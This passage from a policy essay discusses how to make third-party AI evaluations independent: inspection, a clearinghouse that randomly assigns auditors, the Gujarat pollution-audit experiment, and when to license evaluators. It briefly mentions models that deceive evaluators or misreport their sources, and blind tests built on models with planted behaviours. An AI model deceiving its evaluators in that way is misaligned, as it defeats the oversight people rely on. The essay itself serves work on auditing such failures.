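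The main difficulty is finding inspectors, because someone who can tell whether an evaluator misread a model's reasoning could earn a lot doing evaluations instead. Inspection also hasn't made financial audits reliable. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in almost half of the audits it examined, although it picks many of them because they look risky. Even with inspections, the client chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be agreeable.

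### A clearinghouse that assigns the work

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from participating AI companies, and decide which auditor examines which company. Some of the fees would help new auditing firms enter the market. Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to act because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, making oversight of private auditors a more practical role for government.

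Suppose one of five accredited firms is much more lenient than the others. A company that can choose its firm will hire the lenient one every year. If the clearinghouse assigns firms at random, the company will get the lenient one about one year in five. Random assignment also removes that firm's reason to be lenient, because pleasing a client won't bring it more work.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found good evidence for this in a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the ordinary system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. In the experiment, auditors worked for randomly assigned factories, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They reported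 much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It is also easier to re-measure smoke from a chimney than deception by a model. Instead of repeating measurements, a clearinghouse could occasionally run blind tests using models with planted behaviours.

Random assignment has other problems in AI. A lottery could send a cybersecurity team to test biological risks, so the clearinghouse would have to draw only from evaluators with the right specialism. There are so few evaluators that some specialisms might have only two. An embedded evaluator also needs months to learn how a company works, and much of that knowledge would be useless at the next company. Assignments of two or three years would be a sensible compromise.

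The proposal's biggest weakness is that the fees are opt-in, so a company that wants a lenient evaluator can stay out. The clearinghouse would need to give companies an incentive to join, such as a rule that the government will buy AI systems only from participants. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* also favours pooling the money, and argues for creating trusted inspectors before the first disaster. Its model is TÜV, the German inspection bodies that grew out of efforts to stop steam boilers from exploding.

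A scheme could have both an overseer, which could catch an assigned auditor who did careless work, and a clearinghouse, which would reduce the pressure on the auditor to please the client. Neither would give evaluators a right of access, which would take a law like the EU's. Without such a law, a company could still give each new auditor as little access as possible.

### When to start licensing

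Supporters of early licensing can argue that, without it, a company can hire several evaluators and publish only the most favorable report. Suppose a model has a serious fault and each competent evaluator has an 80% chance of finding it. A company that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of receiving a clean report. If it quietly hires three, the chance that at least one misses the fault is $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%, assuming that their errors are independent, even if all three are honest and skilled. If the company can also choose careless evaluators, the reports will be even less reliable, as may have happened with some very cheap SOC 2 audits.

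Opponents doubt that anyone knows enough to write the licensing rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that measure what assessors want them to is still notoriously difficult, and that people disagree about the main risks. A licensing board in early 2026 might have required experience with public hacking contests, but that experience would have been a poor guide to who could test the models released that autumn.

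Licensing could also exclude good researchers. A doctoral student who discovers that a popular model misreports its sources may have no insurance, compliance department or years of auditing experience. A large accounting firm has all three and can spread the cost of applying over hundreds of clients, even if nobody on its staff could have made the discovery. Established firms that hold licences also have a reason to support rules that keep newcomers out.

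The two sides disagree less if anyone can test a model and publish the findings, but only a licensed evaluator's report satisfies a legal duty to have an outside evaluation. The student could still publish findings that embarrass the company, but the company couldn't meet its obligations under Illinois law by hiring a lenient, unlicensed evaluator. California's register works roughly like this, because it restricts a defined kind of audit and not AI research in general.

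Even this narrow licence needs an exam that predicts good work, and nobody has shown that one exists. A state could already adopt rules about independence without such an exam or agreement on what a good misalignment test looks like. It could require companies to disclose every outside evaluation they commission, which would stop them from hiding the two bad reports. It could also ban evaluators and companies from discussing jobs during an evaluation and for some months afterwards, and require evaluators to publish their funding.

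A provisional credential could come next, for people and laboratories with a record of relevant work. It should expire after a year or two so that early holders don't keep an advantage they haven't earned, and New York's idea of an annual review would suit it. Before the state gives anyone a permanent licence, examiners could try planted-behaviour exams on the provisional holders and see whether the scores predict who finds faults in real models. If they do, the exam could become compulsory for reports that a law requires.
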